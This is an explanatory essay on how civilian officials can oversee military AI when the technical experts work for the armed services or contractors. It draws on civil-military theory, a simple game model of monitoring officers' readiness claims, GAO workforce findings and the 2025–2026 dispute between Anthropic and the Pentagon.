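# Civilian control of military AI when the technical experts work for the military

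## What is civilian control, and which claims about military AI must civilians judge?

Civilian control of the military is the rule that civilian authorities decide military policy, including its ends, means and risks, and that the armed forces carry it out. Civilians also decide what equipment the forces may buy and how they may use it. Artificial intelligence (AI) makes these equipment decisions harder because most of the people who understand a given military AI system work for the service that wants it or the company that sells it. The civilians who must approve the system therefore depend on what those people tell them. Political scientists treat this as a case of a principal delegating work to a better-informed agent.

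In *Civil–Military Relations in Democracy*, the scholar Risa Brooks describes civilian control as a process in which elected leaders, helped by staff and civil servants, scrutinize what the military does in peacetime planning and in war. Very few democracies have developed that process fully. Brooks thinks obedience is too low a standard for civilian control, since officers in democracies rarely defy orders openly. Civilians can also have all the authority they need and still decide badly. In India, one of Brooks's cases, bureaucrats are firmly in charge of the armed forces but deal with officers so little, and discount their advice so readily, that procurement and planning suffer.

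### Control and presence

Civilian control also differs from civilian presence, the number of people in a defense ministry who wear no uniform. In its budget request for fiscal year 2021, the US Department of Defense (which the administration now also calls the Department of War) counted about 773,600 full-time civilian posts. About 563,000 of these were in the Army, Navy and Air Force departments, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* on civilian employees. These figures predate the restructuring of this workforce that the department began in 2025, but they show where most defense civilians worked at the time. Uniformed personnel may supervise these civilians, and civilians may supervise uniformed personnel (Congressional Research Service, 2022).

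A civilian engineer who builds target-recognition software in an Army laboratory and reports to a colonel belongs to the organization that civilians are supposed to oversee. The engineer may be candid and may know more about the software than anyone else in government, but the secretary of defense receives the engineer's assessment as the Army's.

The civilians who control the military work in the National Security Council, the Office of the Secretary of Defense and the relevant committees of Congress, according to Alice Hunt Friend in War Room (2026), the online journal of the US Army War College. Friend thinks they have the political experience to weigh military demands against everything else a country wants. US law reflects a similar idea by requiring a retired general to spend ten years out of uniform before becoming secretary of defense, unless Congress grants an exception.

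### The American chain of authority

A 2017 chapter from NDU Press, the National Defense University's publisher, notes that the drafters of the US Constitution gave every power over the armed forces to civilian officials. They divided those powers between Congress, which raises, funds and regulates the forces, and the president, who commands them. According to Friend's *Mightier Than the Sword*, the founders feared a ruler with an army more than the army itself, and wanted civilians to check other civilians. After the Second World War the United States kept a large permanent force, and the worry shifted to whether civilians were strong enough to manage it. Congress created a single secretary over all the services in 1947 and enlarged that official's powers and staff in 1949 and 1958. During this period, much of the initiative on budgets and regulation moved from Congress to the Pentagon.

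Orders now run from the president to the secretary of defense, and from the secretary to eleven combatant commands, the headquarters that conduct operations. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff advises all of them but commands no forces. In a separate line of authority, civilian secretaries lead the Army, Navy and Air Force departments, which organize, train and equip the forces. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on the department describes the secretary of defense's office as a mix of political appointees and civilian employees who help oversee the services and the commands. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO) leads AI policy across the department. Since August 2025 the CDAO has reported to the under secretary for research and engineering, one step further from the secretary than before.

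Service secretaries fit awkwardly into this scheme because they both oversee a service and speak for it. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll, for example, was both the Army's civilian overseer and its chief advocate when he praised Ukraine's battlefield software to the Senate Armed Services Committee for joining every drone, sensor and weapon in one network.

An AI system needs civilian consent at five points on its way to the battlefield:

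- Policy. In June 2026 President Donald Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which set AI policy for all the national security agencies. It gave the secretary of defense 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons. A civilian deputy secretary, Kathleen Hicks, had approved the previous version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Congress can put such rules into law, and a Senate panel approved a proposal to do so in 2026.
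- Budget. Congress authorizes programs and appropriates the money each year. The sums can move fast. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon body for autonomous systems, started in late 2025 with $225 million, and the budget request for fiscal year 2027 sought roughly $54 billion for it, about 240 times as much.
- Purchase. Civilians decide who buys and under what rules. Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered the creation of a single manager for unmanned systems who reports directly to the top, as Williams (2026), in *Under new management*, reported. The slowness of military purchasing is partly deliberate. The Strategy Bridge's *We Want It, What Is It?* traces the cumbersome procedures to civilian control itself, because each purchase creates winners and losers and somebody has to justify the choice.
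- Fielding, which means handing a finished system to units. Hegseth issued a memo in 2026 to reform the long approval process for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons, according to Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*.
- Use. The president and the secretary approve war plans and decide which commander gets which forces. In the autumn of 2026 Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command. Two months later the project's leaders set deadlines for firming it up, as Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported.

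Civilians know different amounts at each stage. A member of Congress who votes to fund a system in its first year is judging a forecast. An official who approves fielding can ask for test results, but by then the department has spent much of the money and units may be waiting for the system.

### What counts as military AI

The best public count comes from *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress. CDAO officials told GAO that the department had reported 378 AI use cases as of February 2026. A use case is a specific scenario in which somebody employs AI, so the figure doesn't show how many machines are running, what they cost or how much damage an error could do.

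Those purposes vary widely. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that a criticism of one kind of military AI often doesn't apply to another, and they want people to name the system they mean. Reassurances should be just as specific, because a good record in sorting documents is not evidence that AI in a missile will be reliable.

Once activated, an autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further action by a human operator. One example is LRASM, an American long-range anti-ship missile. People choose where to send it and set its limits, and it can then pick out a particular ship within a group. Armed forces have had simpler weapons of this type for decades.

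A decision-support system finds, ranks or recommends, and leaves the decision to a person. Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017, detects and identifies objects in images and video, and directs analysts to activity that looks abnormal. In March 2026, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg made the Maven Smart System a program of record, which is a formally established acquisition program.

Office tools handle the Pentagon's paperwork. In October 2026 the department launched a pilot program that uses AI to manage the classification of sensitive information (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*, 2026). Its chief information officer also signed procedures in August for writing software with AI help (Harper, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, 2026). The classification project may matter more than the term "office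 tool" suggests, because secrecy markings determine who may read about all the other systems.

The line between autonomous weapons and decision-support software is blurry. In *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande point out that targeting software can already fuse sensor feeds and assign targets to drones. Without human approval, this software would be selecting and engaging targets as Directive 3000.09 uses those terms, so they want the directive to cover it. The same weapon can also fall on either side of the line. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, some weapons can now operate fully autonomously, and only doctrine and policy make them semi-autonomous. A civilian who hears "semi-autonomous" should therefore ask whether the word describes what the weapon can do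 or how it is currently allowed to be used.

### Three kinds of claim

When the military or a contractor asks civilians to approve an AI system, the case nearly always rests on some mix of three claims.

A reliability claim is a claim that the system works. NSPM-11 defines reliability as performing "as required, without failure, under given conditions", so the claim covers only those conditions. The memorandum uses a separate term, robustness, for how well a system maintains its performance as circumstances change, including outside the conditions its designers intended. A system can be highly reliable on a clear day over a desert and still perform badly in other conditions.

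An autonomy claim is a claim that humans stay in charge. US policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a phrase that has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. NSPM-11 adds controllability, the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and to take corrective action. A system can meet the second standard without meeting the first. For example, an operator who watches a weapon strike the wrong building and then shuts it down has taken corrective action, but nobody exercised judgment about that strike beforehand.

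A necessity claim is a claim that the armed forces need the system now. It usually combines a statement about an adversary, a statement that existing equipment cannot do the job, and a statement about the consequences of delay. NSPM-11 opens with the necessity claim that competitors kept developing and deploying military AI while bureaucracy slowed American adoption.

### One briefing, three kinds of evidence

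Suppose an Army colonel briefs an assistant secretary on software that spots armored vehicles in drone video and reports them to a gunner. The colonel says, and believes, that the software was right in 94 percent of trials, that a soldier approves every shot, and that the Army must place its order this quarter because a rival army will have the same capability within a year.

The 94 percent could mean that the software flags 94 of every 100 armored vehicles and wrongly flags 6 of every 100 other objects. In that case, if half the objects in the trials were armored vehicles, 94 percent of the alerts were correct. At a front where only one object in a hundred is an armored vehicle, 10,000 objects would include 100 armored vehicles, and the software would flag 94 of them. It would also flag 594 of the 9,900 trucks, tractors and sheds. Only about one alert in seven would be correct, although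 its error rates are the same as in the trials. To judge the reliability claim, the assistant secretary needs results from an operational test, a trial by typical users in realistic conditions, with the errors broken down by type.

The colonel might cite the size of the training set instead. Wood and colleagues discuss a South Korean anti-tank missile, the Cheongeom, whose targeting algorithm was trained on more than 800,000 frames. They calculate that this is 3.7 to 9.25 hours of video, depending on the frame rate, and doubt that it is enough. The comparison is a bit unfair, since engineers presumably choose training frames for variety. Still, it shows that nobody can conclude much from a large number of images without knowing which vehicles, seasons and camouflage they cover.

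Even a high accuracy figure can't settle whether the soldier is in charge. If those 688 alerts arrive within an hour, the soldier has about five seconds for each. People also tend to accept what a machine recommends, which psychologists call automation bias. Evidence for the autonomy claim would come from the design and from records of use. Civilians would need to know whether the gun can fire without approval, how long soldiers looked before approving, how often they refused, and whether they caught false alerts that testers had planted. They would also need to know what happens when jamming cuts the link to the operator, because some Ukrainian firms sell modules that let a drone finish its attack after it loses contact.

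Judging the necessity claim requires intelligence about the rival, a comparison with weapons the Army already has, and an estimate of what the Army would lose by testing for six more months. Such claims can be unclear even in careful published work. Bondar and Mande warn against indefinite caution, arguing that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine. Earlier in the same paper, they write that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone or similar platform, and that Russia has come closest. An official could set quite different deadlines depending on which statement they relied on. Even with perfect intelligence, somebody has to decide how much risk of wrongful killing is worth accepting to close a gap sooner. The colonel can inform that decision but has no special authority to make it.

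In the meeting, the colonel can answer doubts about one claim by citing another. If the assistant secretary worries about false alerts, the colonel can point to the soldier who approves every shot. If the assistant secretary asks how carefully the soldier can look, the colonel can return to the 94 percent figure, and can answer a request for more testing with the rival's one-year deadline. The assistant secretary has only the colonel's summary, and the evidence needed to check the claims is scattered. The program office and the contractor hold the test data, the unit holds the approval records, and intelligence staffs hold the estimate of the rival.

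## What do theories of civil–military relations say about experts in uniform?

If the assistant secretary still doubts the colonel's software after the briefing, one of them has to give way. Political scientists have argued since the 1950s about when a civilian should overrule an officer on a professional matter. They mostly had troop numbers and bombing targets in mind, but their theories also apply to disputes about whether an AI system is ready, and they lead to quite different answers.

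Calling a system "ready" means judging both how well it performs and how much risk to accept. The colonel probably knows more than the assistant secretary about performance, but has no special authority on how much risk to accept.

### Huntington's autonomous profession

American officers usually learn Samuel Huntington's theory first. In *The Soldier and the State* (1957), Huntington looked for an arrangement that would keep a military both obedient and good at fighting. His answer was objective control. Civilians would decide when and why to use force. Officers would plan and run the operations, stay out of politics and become experts in what he called the "management of violence".

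The Ashbrook Center's *Democracy at Arms* describes civilian control as a bargain. Civilians give officers autonomy in military affairs, and in return the officer corps "stands ready to carry out the wishes of any civilian group" that holds legitimate authority. On this theory, civilian meddling is dangerous because it undermines the professionalism that keeps officers obedient.

A strict follower of Huntington would let the colonel judge how well their software performs. It is less clear who should decide whether to field it, because Huntington gives both officers and civilians decisions about weapons. According to Peter Feaver and Richard Kohn's summary in a 2021 article that the National Defense University gives to senior officers, officers decide matters of weapons, operations and tactics, while civilians decide which weapons to buy. So the assistant secretary could refuse to buy the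 software but shouldn't tell the Army that its trials were too easy. This is odd, because easy trials would be the best reason to refuse.

Brooks, in *Paradoxes of Professionalism* (2020), attacks the underlying assumption that military activity is easy to tell from political activity. In one of Brooks's examples, the 2009 review of strategy in Afghanistan, General Stanley McChrystal pushed for more troops, and American commanders seemed to play down the political limits on what those troops could achieve. Ten years later McChrystal reflected that the war was the civilians' responsibility but that, as a "technician", he had needed the troops to meet his operational objectives. Brooks finds this a strikingly narrow view of a commander's job. A colonel who reports that the software met its specification, and leaves every other question to someone else, takes the same view.

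AI adds a difficulty that Huntington didn't face in 1957. The case for autonomy rests on officers knowing their work better than outsiders do. But whether software trained on summer video will recognize a tank under snow is a question about statistics, and an infantry colonel may have no more training in statistics than a civilian assistant secretary. Huntington wrote in *Power, Expertise and the Military Profession* (1963) that technology had made the management of violence more skilled and complex, and that officers' need for expertise was growing while their political influence declined. He also wrote that the large permanent forces of the Cold War required new methods of civilian control.

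Defenders of objective control can answer that the line between military and political questions still exists even if it is blurry. If political appointees reopen every technical finding, officers will learn to produce the findings that appointees like. An appointee who ignores a failed trial because the program is popular does the damage Huntington feared. This is a good argument for protecting the people who run the trials, but a much weaker one for deferring to the people who want the system, such as the colonel in the briefing.

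The historical record also gives Huntington's theory little support. Huntington thought objective control would let the United States prevail in the Cold War. The United States did prevail, but Feaver, quoted in the Ashbrook Center's *Civilian Rumsfeld*, replied that by many of Huntington's own indicators civilians never adopted objective control. The argument continues in Small Wars Journal's *It's Time to Ditch Huntington* (2025), which links the theory to American failures in long counterinsurgency campaigns.

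### Janowitz and shared values

The sociologist Morris Janowitz expected soldiers and civilians to become more alike. In *The Professional Soldier* (1960), he observed that technology was giving officers jobs like those of civilian managers and engineers. He thought officers who shared their society's values would restrain themselves. Huntington wanted nearly the opposite. As Brooks explains, Huntington believed that a military professional had to live apart from a liberal society, psychologically as well as physically.

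If Janowitz is right, the assistant secretary should rarely need to overrule anyone. A colonel who cares about the farmers on those tractors as much as the voters do would bring up the false alerts without being asked. The idea is especially attractive for AI because civilians don't see much of the work that matters. For example, somebody decides which failed runs count as failures and which are recorded as equipment trouble, and only that person's standards govern the choice.

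Feaver's *The Civil-military Problematique* (1996) objects that Huntington and Janowitz, though they disagree, both rely on professionalism. Feaver's puzzle is how a military can be strong enough to do whatever civilians ask and subordinate enough to do only what they authorize. Saying that good officers will behave well doesn't give civilians a way to check whether they do. A follower of Janowitz can reply that inspectors never see everything, so any system of control depends partly on values. That seems right, but it only supports relying on values in addition to checking. The assistant secretary can't use the general decency of Army officers as evidence about one piece of software, and even a decent colonel won't correct a wrong figure that they sincerely believe.

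### Cohen's unequal dialogue

Cohen (2003), in *Supreme Command*, compares the standard view to surgery. The patient decides whether to have the operation and perhaps who performs it, but does not choose the scalpel. Cohen argues that four civilian war leaders, Abraham Lincoln, Georges Clemenceau, Winston Churchill and David Ben-Gurion, won because they constantly interfered in how the military did its work. They asked about tactics, particular pieces of equipment and measures of success, all of which the standard view treats as meddling.

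Cohen calls the right relationship an "unequal dialogue", in which both sides speak bluntly, civilians may go into any detail they like, and the civilian has the last word. Even so, the leaders he describes seldom overruled their commanders or gave them direct orders. They questioned and nagged them, and often made them furious.

Churchill's government, for example, had to consider whether to raise the speed of Atlantic convoys by two knots. The ships in a faster convoy would be safer, but more ships would be too slow to join it. Naval officers could estimate the losses at either speed. Britain's survival depended on those cargoes, so the choice of which risk to run was political, even though it looked technical.

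The colonel's software has a similar setting, a confidence threshold above which it reports an object. Lowering the threshold catches more armored vehicles but also flags more tractors. An engineer can set it without anyone noticing that the choice determines who bears the risk. On Cohen's view, the assistant secretary should ask who chose the threshold, what the alternatives were, and what results each produced.

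The assistant secretary should also ask more than one officer. Feaver and Kohn point out that when President George W. Bush considered sending more troops to Iraq in 2006, distinguished officers advised both for and against it. They describe Lincoln's problem as deciding which generals to listen to. A civilian who turns down an AI system will often be siding with one group of military experts against another, which is less dramatic than overruling the military as a whole.

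The four leaders in *Supreme Command* are a poor guide to what most civilian officials can do. Cohen describes all four as fascinated by technology, masters of detail, and students of war who in many ways knew it as well as their generals did, and few assistant secretaries fit that description. The book also can't establish that probing causes victory, because all four leaders won and it includes none who probed and lost.

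Critics of civilian interference usually bring up the Vietnam War, when President Lyndon Johnson and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara picked bombing targets in North Vietnam themselves. Cohen argues that the two men interfered in the wrong place, because they never questioned the assumptions behind the search-and-destroy operations on which the ground war depended. The lesson for civilians is to question assumptions, which takes less technical knowledge than it might seem. For example, a civilian can ask which weather, vehicles and camouflage an AI system's trials left out without having a degree in machine learning.

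Recognizing an evasive answer is harder. Brooks notes that officers return to school at set points in their careers, while defense civilians have no comparable path, and that even civilians who once served saw only a snapshot of the work they later oversee. Brooks wants governments to pay for professional training for defense civil servants. Cohen's theory needs similar training, since ordinary officials would otherwise have to behave like Churchill without his preparation.

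Echevarria (2020), in *The New Unequal Dialogue*, worries that AI will give the military even more influence in its discussions with civilian leaders. In 2003 the Army's chief of staff, General Eric Shinseki, told senators that stabilizing Iraq would take several hundred thousand soldiers. The Pentagon's civilian leaders dismissed the estimate as "wildly off the mark", and could do so because it was one experienced man's opinion. Echevarria imagines the same estimate backed by a respected AI analysis of past campaigns. Civilians could still legally reject it, but they would gain little by doing so and lose a great deal if they were wrong. Echevarria also cites Huntington's warning that democracies may have more to fear from a military expert with superior technical knowledge than from the open threat of a coup.

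Echevarria calls the argument speculative and partly answers it by noting that civilians can buy their own analysis. But that brings in a company, whose software civilians must then judge as well as the Army's. Echevarria also wonders whether a more equal dialogue, with some military veto, might serve the country better. This seems premature for AI systems. A veto would make sense if officers' advice had become reliably better than civilian judgment, and someone would have to check the software behind the advice to establish that.

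### The right to be wrong

Feaver's best-known claim is that civilians have a right to be wrong. Feaver and Kohn trace civilian authority to elections. Voters choose and remove politicians, who don't have to be wiser than generals to be in charge of them. Officers should argue as hard as they can before a decision. Afterward they must carry out any legal order, even one they think is foolish or immoral.

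Civilians may therefore refuse the colonel's software even if it works perfectly, but Feaver and Kohn think only the president and the secretary of defense should give the military orders. Other civilians may demand information if the president or the secretary has assigned them to oversee military affairs. The assistant secretary can therefore insist on seeing the trial data and recommend against the purchase, but an order to the Army has to come from the secretary. Officers who resent the questions sometimes quip that they believe in civilian control but this is the wrong civilian, a remark Feaver and Kohn have heard many times.

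Civilians' right to be wrong looks less appealing to the people harmed by their mistakes. A gunner may die because a civilian blocked a good system, or a farmer because a civilian approved a bad one, while the civilian may lose office. Feaver and Kohn answer that it is the voters' job to punish unwise leaders, and that officers with a private veto would answer to nobody. This is persuasive for decisions that voters can see, but weaker for a targeting system whose test results are secret, because voters can't punish a mistake they never hear about. Looking back over thirty years of American experience, Feaver (2025) also acknowledges in *Right or Wrong?* that the norm strains military professionalism.

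The doctrine is most useful to the assistant secretary for the duties it places on the colonel. Feaver and Kohn say that the civilian's right to be wrong includes a right to hear workable options, and that advisers who hide options or information spoil the process. They also say that civilians dislike the phrase "best military advice" because it suggests that only one answer exists and that rejecting it will have consequences if the advice leaks. *The Irony of American Civil-Military Relations* (2015) reports a similar argument by the scholar Jim Golby, who would ask whether officers gave candid expert advice before the decision instead of debating whether they should resign in protest. By that standard, a colonel who reports 94 percent and leaves out the false alerts has taken part of the decision away from the civilian.

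Feaver and Kohn also describe friction that involves no dishonesty. Officers want decisions early so they have time to plan, while civilians close to the president want to decide as late as possible to keep options open. The colonel's request for an order this quarter may reflect that preference for early decisions as much as any fact about the enemy.

None of this explains why a civilian's judgment would be any good. Friend's explanation is that civilians have political experience. For the software, this implies that the assistant secretary should have the final say on risk, because a mistaken strike could lead an ally to withdraw permission to use a base, or turn the country's own public against the war. The colonel's job provides no particular reason to consider those consequences and no training in how to assess them.

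The weakness in this account is that civilians can weigh a risk only if they know how large it is, and they get that number from the colonel. An assistant secretary with good political judgment will still make a bad decision after being told that 6 percent of alerts are false when, at the front, six in seven are. Friend's position can survive this objection if civilians treat questions of acceptable risk differently from questions of performance. They can overrule the colonel on how much risk to accept. Instead of guessing at performance, they can send the colonel's claim back and ask someone else to measure it.

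### Feaver's monitoring game

How much the assistant secretary should trust the word "ready" depends partly on what happens to officers who use it too freely. *Armed servants* (Feaver, 2003) models civilian control as a relationship between a civilian principal and a better-informed military agent. Economists call this knowledge gap information asymmetry. Feaver says the agent is "working" when it does what the principal would want and "shirking" when it doesn't, so even an officer who works all weekend on a misleading briefing is shirking.

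In this theory, officers' obedience depends on whether they expect civilians to catch and punish misbehavior. Civilians can monitor lightly, mostly by reading what the military sends them, or intrusively, by demanding raw data and sending their own people to the trials. The Ashbrook Center explains that monitoring is likely to be less intrusive when it takes more resources.

A simplified version of the game shows what AI might change. Suppose an officer knows that a system isn't ready, and can either admit this or overstate its readiness. Overstating brings a gain *b*, such as the survival of a program or equipment that the unit badly wants. Civilians detect the overstatement with probability *p* and then impose a penalty *s*, such as a lost promotion, so the expected penalty is *p* × *s*. Telling the truth brings neither gain nor penalty, so the officer does better by overstating whenever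 *b* is greater than *p* × *s*.

Let *b* be 2 and *s* be 10. All numbers in this example are illustrative. Overstating is then worthwhile if the chance of detection is below 0.2. Light monitoring, with a 0.1 chance of detection, doesn't deter it, but intrusive monitoring, with a 0.4 chance, does.

Suppose the system is opaque, meaning that even experts can't readily explain why it produces a given output. Inspectors can test artillery shells by firing a batch and counting the duds, but good trial results for an opaque image recognizer may only mean that the trials resembled the training data. When the system fails later, the officer can blame unusual conditions. If opacity cuts the chance of detection under intrusive monitoring from 0.4 to 0.15, the expected penalty falls to 1.5. That is less than the gain of 2, so the officer again has an incentive to overstate, even though civilians are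 monitoring as closely as before.

Civilians must also decide whether monitoring is less of a burden than the harm it prevents. Suppose relying on an overstated claim does them 6 units of harm unless they detect it in time. Light monitoring imposes no burden, and intrusive monitoring imposes 3 units.

| Monitoring | Chance of detection | Expected penalty | Officer's net gain from overstating | Officer's best choice | Civilians' expected loss, including monitoring |
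|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 0.10 | 1 | 1 | Overstate | 5.4 |
| Intrusive, system open to inspection | 0.40 | 4 | −2 | Tell the truth | 3 |
| Intrusive, opaque system | 0.15 | 1.5 | 0.5 | Overstate | 8.1 |

When inspectors can understand the system, intrusive monitoring imposes a burden equal to 3 units of harm and prevents 5.4 units of expected harm, so civilians should use it. When the system is opaque, the officer overstates even under intrusive monitoring, which catches only a few more cases and prevents 0.3 units of expected harm for the same burden. Civilians who consider only this burden and the harm prevented will go back to light monitoring. An official may therefore stop asking hard questions about an opaque system because the questions accomplish little.

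In the game, whether the assistant secretary should overrule an officer who calls the system ready depends on whether monitoring deters overstatement. If it does, the officer's report is informative, and the assistant secretary should usually accept it as a statement about performance. If it doesn't, officers in this example would call the system ready whether or not it was, so the assistant secretary learns nothing from the report and should hold back approval until better evidence arrives.

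With a detection chance of 0.15, raising the penalty above about 13.3 would restore deterrence, but only if civilians were willing to impose it. Bessner and Lorber (2012), in *Toward a Theory of Civil–Military Punishment*, examine two cases in which they see little doubt that a general was insubordinate. President Harry Truman fired General Douglas MacArthur for defying him during the Korean War. General Colin Powell blocked President Bill Clinton's plan to let gay people serve openly, but remained chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff until his term ended.

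Officers presumably notice how often civilians punish. If civilians punish only half of those they catch, the expected penalty under intrusive monitoring of an inspectable system drops from 4 to 2, which equals the gain from overstating. A very heavy penalty creates another problem, because an officer who honestly didn't know about a flaw can look just like one who hid it. If both lose their careers, sensible officers will stop vouching for anything new.

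That leaves the chance of detection and the gain. Civilians can raise the chance of detection by refusing to buy systems that don't keep usable records, or by having someone independent run the trials. They can lower the gain by not tying an officer's promotion to the survival of one program. These measures depend on civilians wanting to know the truth, and some would rather have the system quickly.

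Many officers would find the model insulting, since it assumes they will lie when they expect to gain from it. *Principled Agents*, an article from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, keeps the agency framework but adds the culture of each armed service. To include this in the game, suppose that an officer who misleads a civilian suffers a loss even when nobody finds out, because the lie violates what the officer's service stands for. Call that loss *v*. The officer now gains from overstating only if *b* is greater than *p* × *s* + *v*. For the opaque system, any *v* above 0.5 keeps the officer honest.

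So Janowitz's shared values matter most where monitoring is least effective. Feaver has moved partly toward this view, and now urges scholars to work on strengthening the norms that build trust between civilians and officers. Such values stop officers from saying things they know to be false. But they don't stop a colonel who has read the contractor's report and believes the 94 percent figure from passing it on in good faith.

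## Who understands military AI: officers, civilian officials or companies?

Officers, government engineers and companies each hold part of the knowledge about military AI, whereas theories of civil–military relations usually assume that the military is the expert. A colonel who repeats a contractor's accuracy figure in good faith, for example, isn't really the expert on the software. Civilians also need to know some things that nobody has found out yet.

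### Does AI widen the knowledge gap?

Brooks argues in War on the Rocks' *Technology and Future War Will Test U.S. Civil-Military Relations* that political appointees will need technical training to oversee the military well, and that even then they may struggle to challenge arguments that officers draw from AI. Brooks gives the example of a 2016 match of the board game Go, in which Google's AlphaGo program made a move so strange that its opponent, the champion Lee Sedol, left the room to think about it. A general might one day bring civilians an equally baffling recommendation. Brooks expects some civilians to suspect that officers are using AI to justify a strategy they already wanted, and thinks AI will give officers more opportunities to shirk civilian direction.

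Lee at least found out whether the move was any good, because AlphaGo won the game. *Integrators at War* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2025) points out that decisions about going to war offer no such check. If an AI system classifies an enemy's troop movements as preparation for an attack and a government strikes first, nobody can observe what the enemy would otherwise have done. Brooks's worry is most convincing for one-off strategic advice and weaker for software that does the same task thousands of times, because an overseer can count false alerts without understanding how the software produces them.

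Civilians can also use AI themselves. In August 2025 Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, announced an agreement to supply a government version to all three branches of the US government, including Congress. A congressional aide with a tool like that could get through a long test report in an afternoon. Given the error rates and the share of armored vehicles at the front, the aide could also work out that only one alert in seven would be correct. The tool can help make up for an aide's lack of technical skill, but it can't supply error rates that the program office hasn't released.

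If civilians do buy their own analysis, Echevarria expects them to compete with the officers for ever better analysis. The company with the best record of predictions would have the most influence and charge accordingly, and its advice might weaken the civilians' position as easily as strengthen it. Officers would depend on such companies too. Echevarria imagines the military punishing some commanders for ignoring the official analysis and others for following it when they should have known not to.

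A different reply to Brooks is that much of what makes military AI work or fail is not especially technical. Müller and colleagues distinguish the developers who build a system from the users who act on its output, and focus on the integrators who fit it into an organization. Integrators have to tell developers how people will use the system and teach users what its output means. Even a well-built system can fail if they do this badly.

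Müller and colleagues illustrate the problem with Japanese naval codes in 1942. The Japanese kept using the same codewords for places, which helped American codebreakers work out that an attack on Midway was coming. To confirm it, the Americans broadcast a false message that Midway was short of water, and the Japanese repeated the news using their codeword for the island. With better training, the people who used the codes would have varied the codewords.

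An inspector who knew no mathematics could have noticed that clerks were reusing codewords. An outsider can likewise ask ordinary questions about the organization behind the colonel's software, such as who chose the training video, what gunners learn about false alerts, and who reads their complaints. The outsider still needs permission to see the records and enough knowledge of statistics to interpret them.

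So AI probably widens the gap between the people who build these systems and everyone else more than it widens the gap between officers and civilians. Brooks partly anticipates this, noting that the military may have less exclusive expertise as it relies more on technology firms.

### Skills inside the government

In December 2023, GAO found that the Department of Defense couldn't fully identify who was in its AI workforce or which jobs required AI skills. The department had written descriptions of AI work roles and identified some relevant occupations, such as computer scientist. But it hadn't made anyone responsible for the remaining steps, such as marking those roles in its personnel databases, or set a timeline for finishing them.

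In August 2024 the department promised to mark the roles by September 2026 and complete related work by the end of March 2027. It also said it needed more money. A year later it had given GAO no further update, and in September 2025 GAO still listed all three of its recommendations as open, with one partly addressed.

Meanwhile, the department eliminated roughly 78,000 civilian positions in 2025, about a tenth of the total, according to Military Times' *Pentagon failed to assess impact of cuts to civilian workforce, watchdog finds*. Secretary Hegseth had frozen hiring that February, so nobody could fill a vacant civilian post without his approval. His stated aim was a more efficient and responsive government. The law forbids such reductions without an analysis of their effects, and in 2026 GAO found that the department had no plan to review them. The Pentagon replied that it was evaluating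 GAO's findings.

Those 78,000 positions covered every kind of work, and the total doesn't show how many AI specialists left. The department hadn't finished identifying those specialists, so it would struggle to work out the number afterward. Since most defense civilians work for the services, the cuts may have removed both engineers who could have warned the colonel about the contractor's figure and people who could have helped the assistant secretary question it. But the department may have kept most of its scarce experts.

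### What the supplier knows

The Pentagon buys its most capable general-purpose AI models from companies. American defense and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from a lawsuit between Anthropic and the Pentagon in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest public account of who knows what about such a model. Anthropic trains the model, Claude, and knows the most about how it behaves. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each new version before approving it, and Anthropic neither runs nor supervises those tests. Once a model is on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic can't change it, switch it off or see what users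 ask it. The company may therefore know why Claude makes a certain kind of mistake but not whether an analyst has based a decision on one.

This adds another stage of delegation for civilians. They rely on the military, which relies on the company, and either may leave something out of its reports.

Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, worry that suppliers can influence military choices without giving orders. A supplier can write limits into the contract or the model, change the product, threaten to withdraw it, or disclose little about how it works. Users may also gradually adjust their expectations to what one company's product does well. Wei and Shu want governments to treat models as replaceable parts and keep control of the software around them, including the logs and the final approval of any action. They would ask whether a mission could continue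 if one supplier changed its policy or withdrew.

This is a useful question, but Wei and Shu are promoting their own design and report no experiments. Their remedy also moves control from the company to the military organization that runs the system, which helps civilian overseers only if they can read the logs.

### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon's contracts for Claude had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the autumn of 2025, the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

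Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the company's training and testing showed Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. Anthropic also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier.

Hegseth met Amodei in February 2026. According to an Anthropic executive's undisputed account, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise the department would designate the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services. The deadline passed on February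 27. Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving those that already relied on them, such as the Pentagon, up to six months, and Hegseth ordered the designation.

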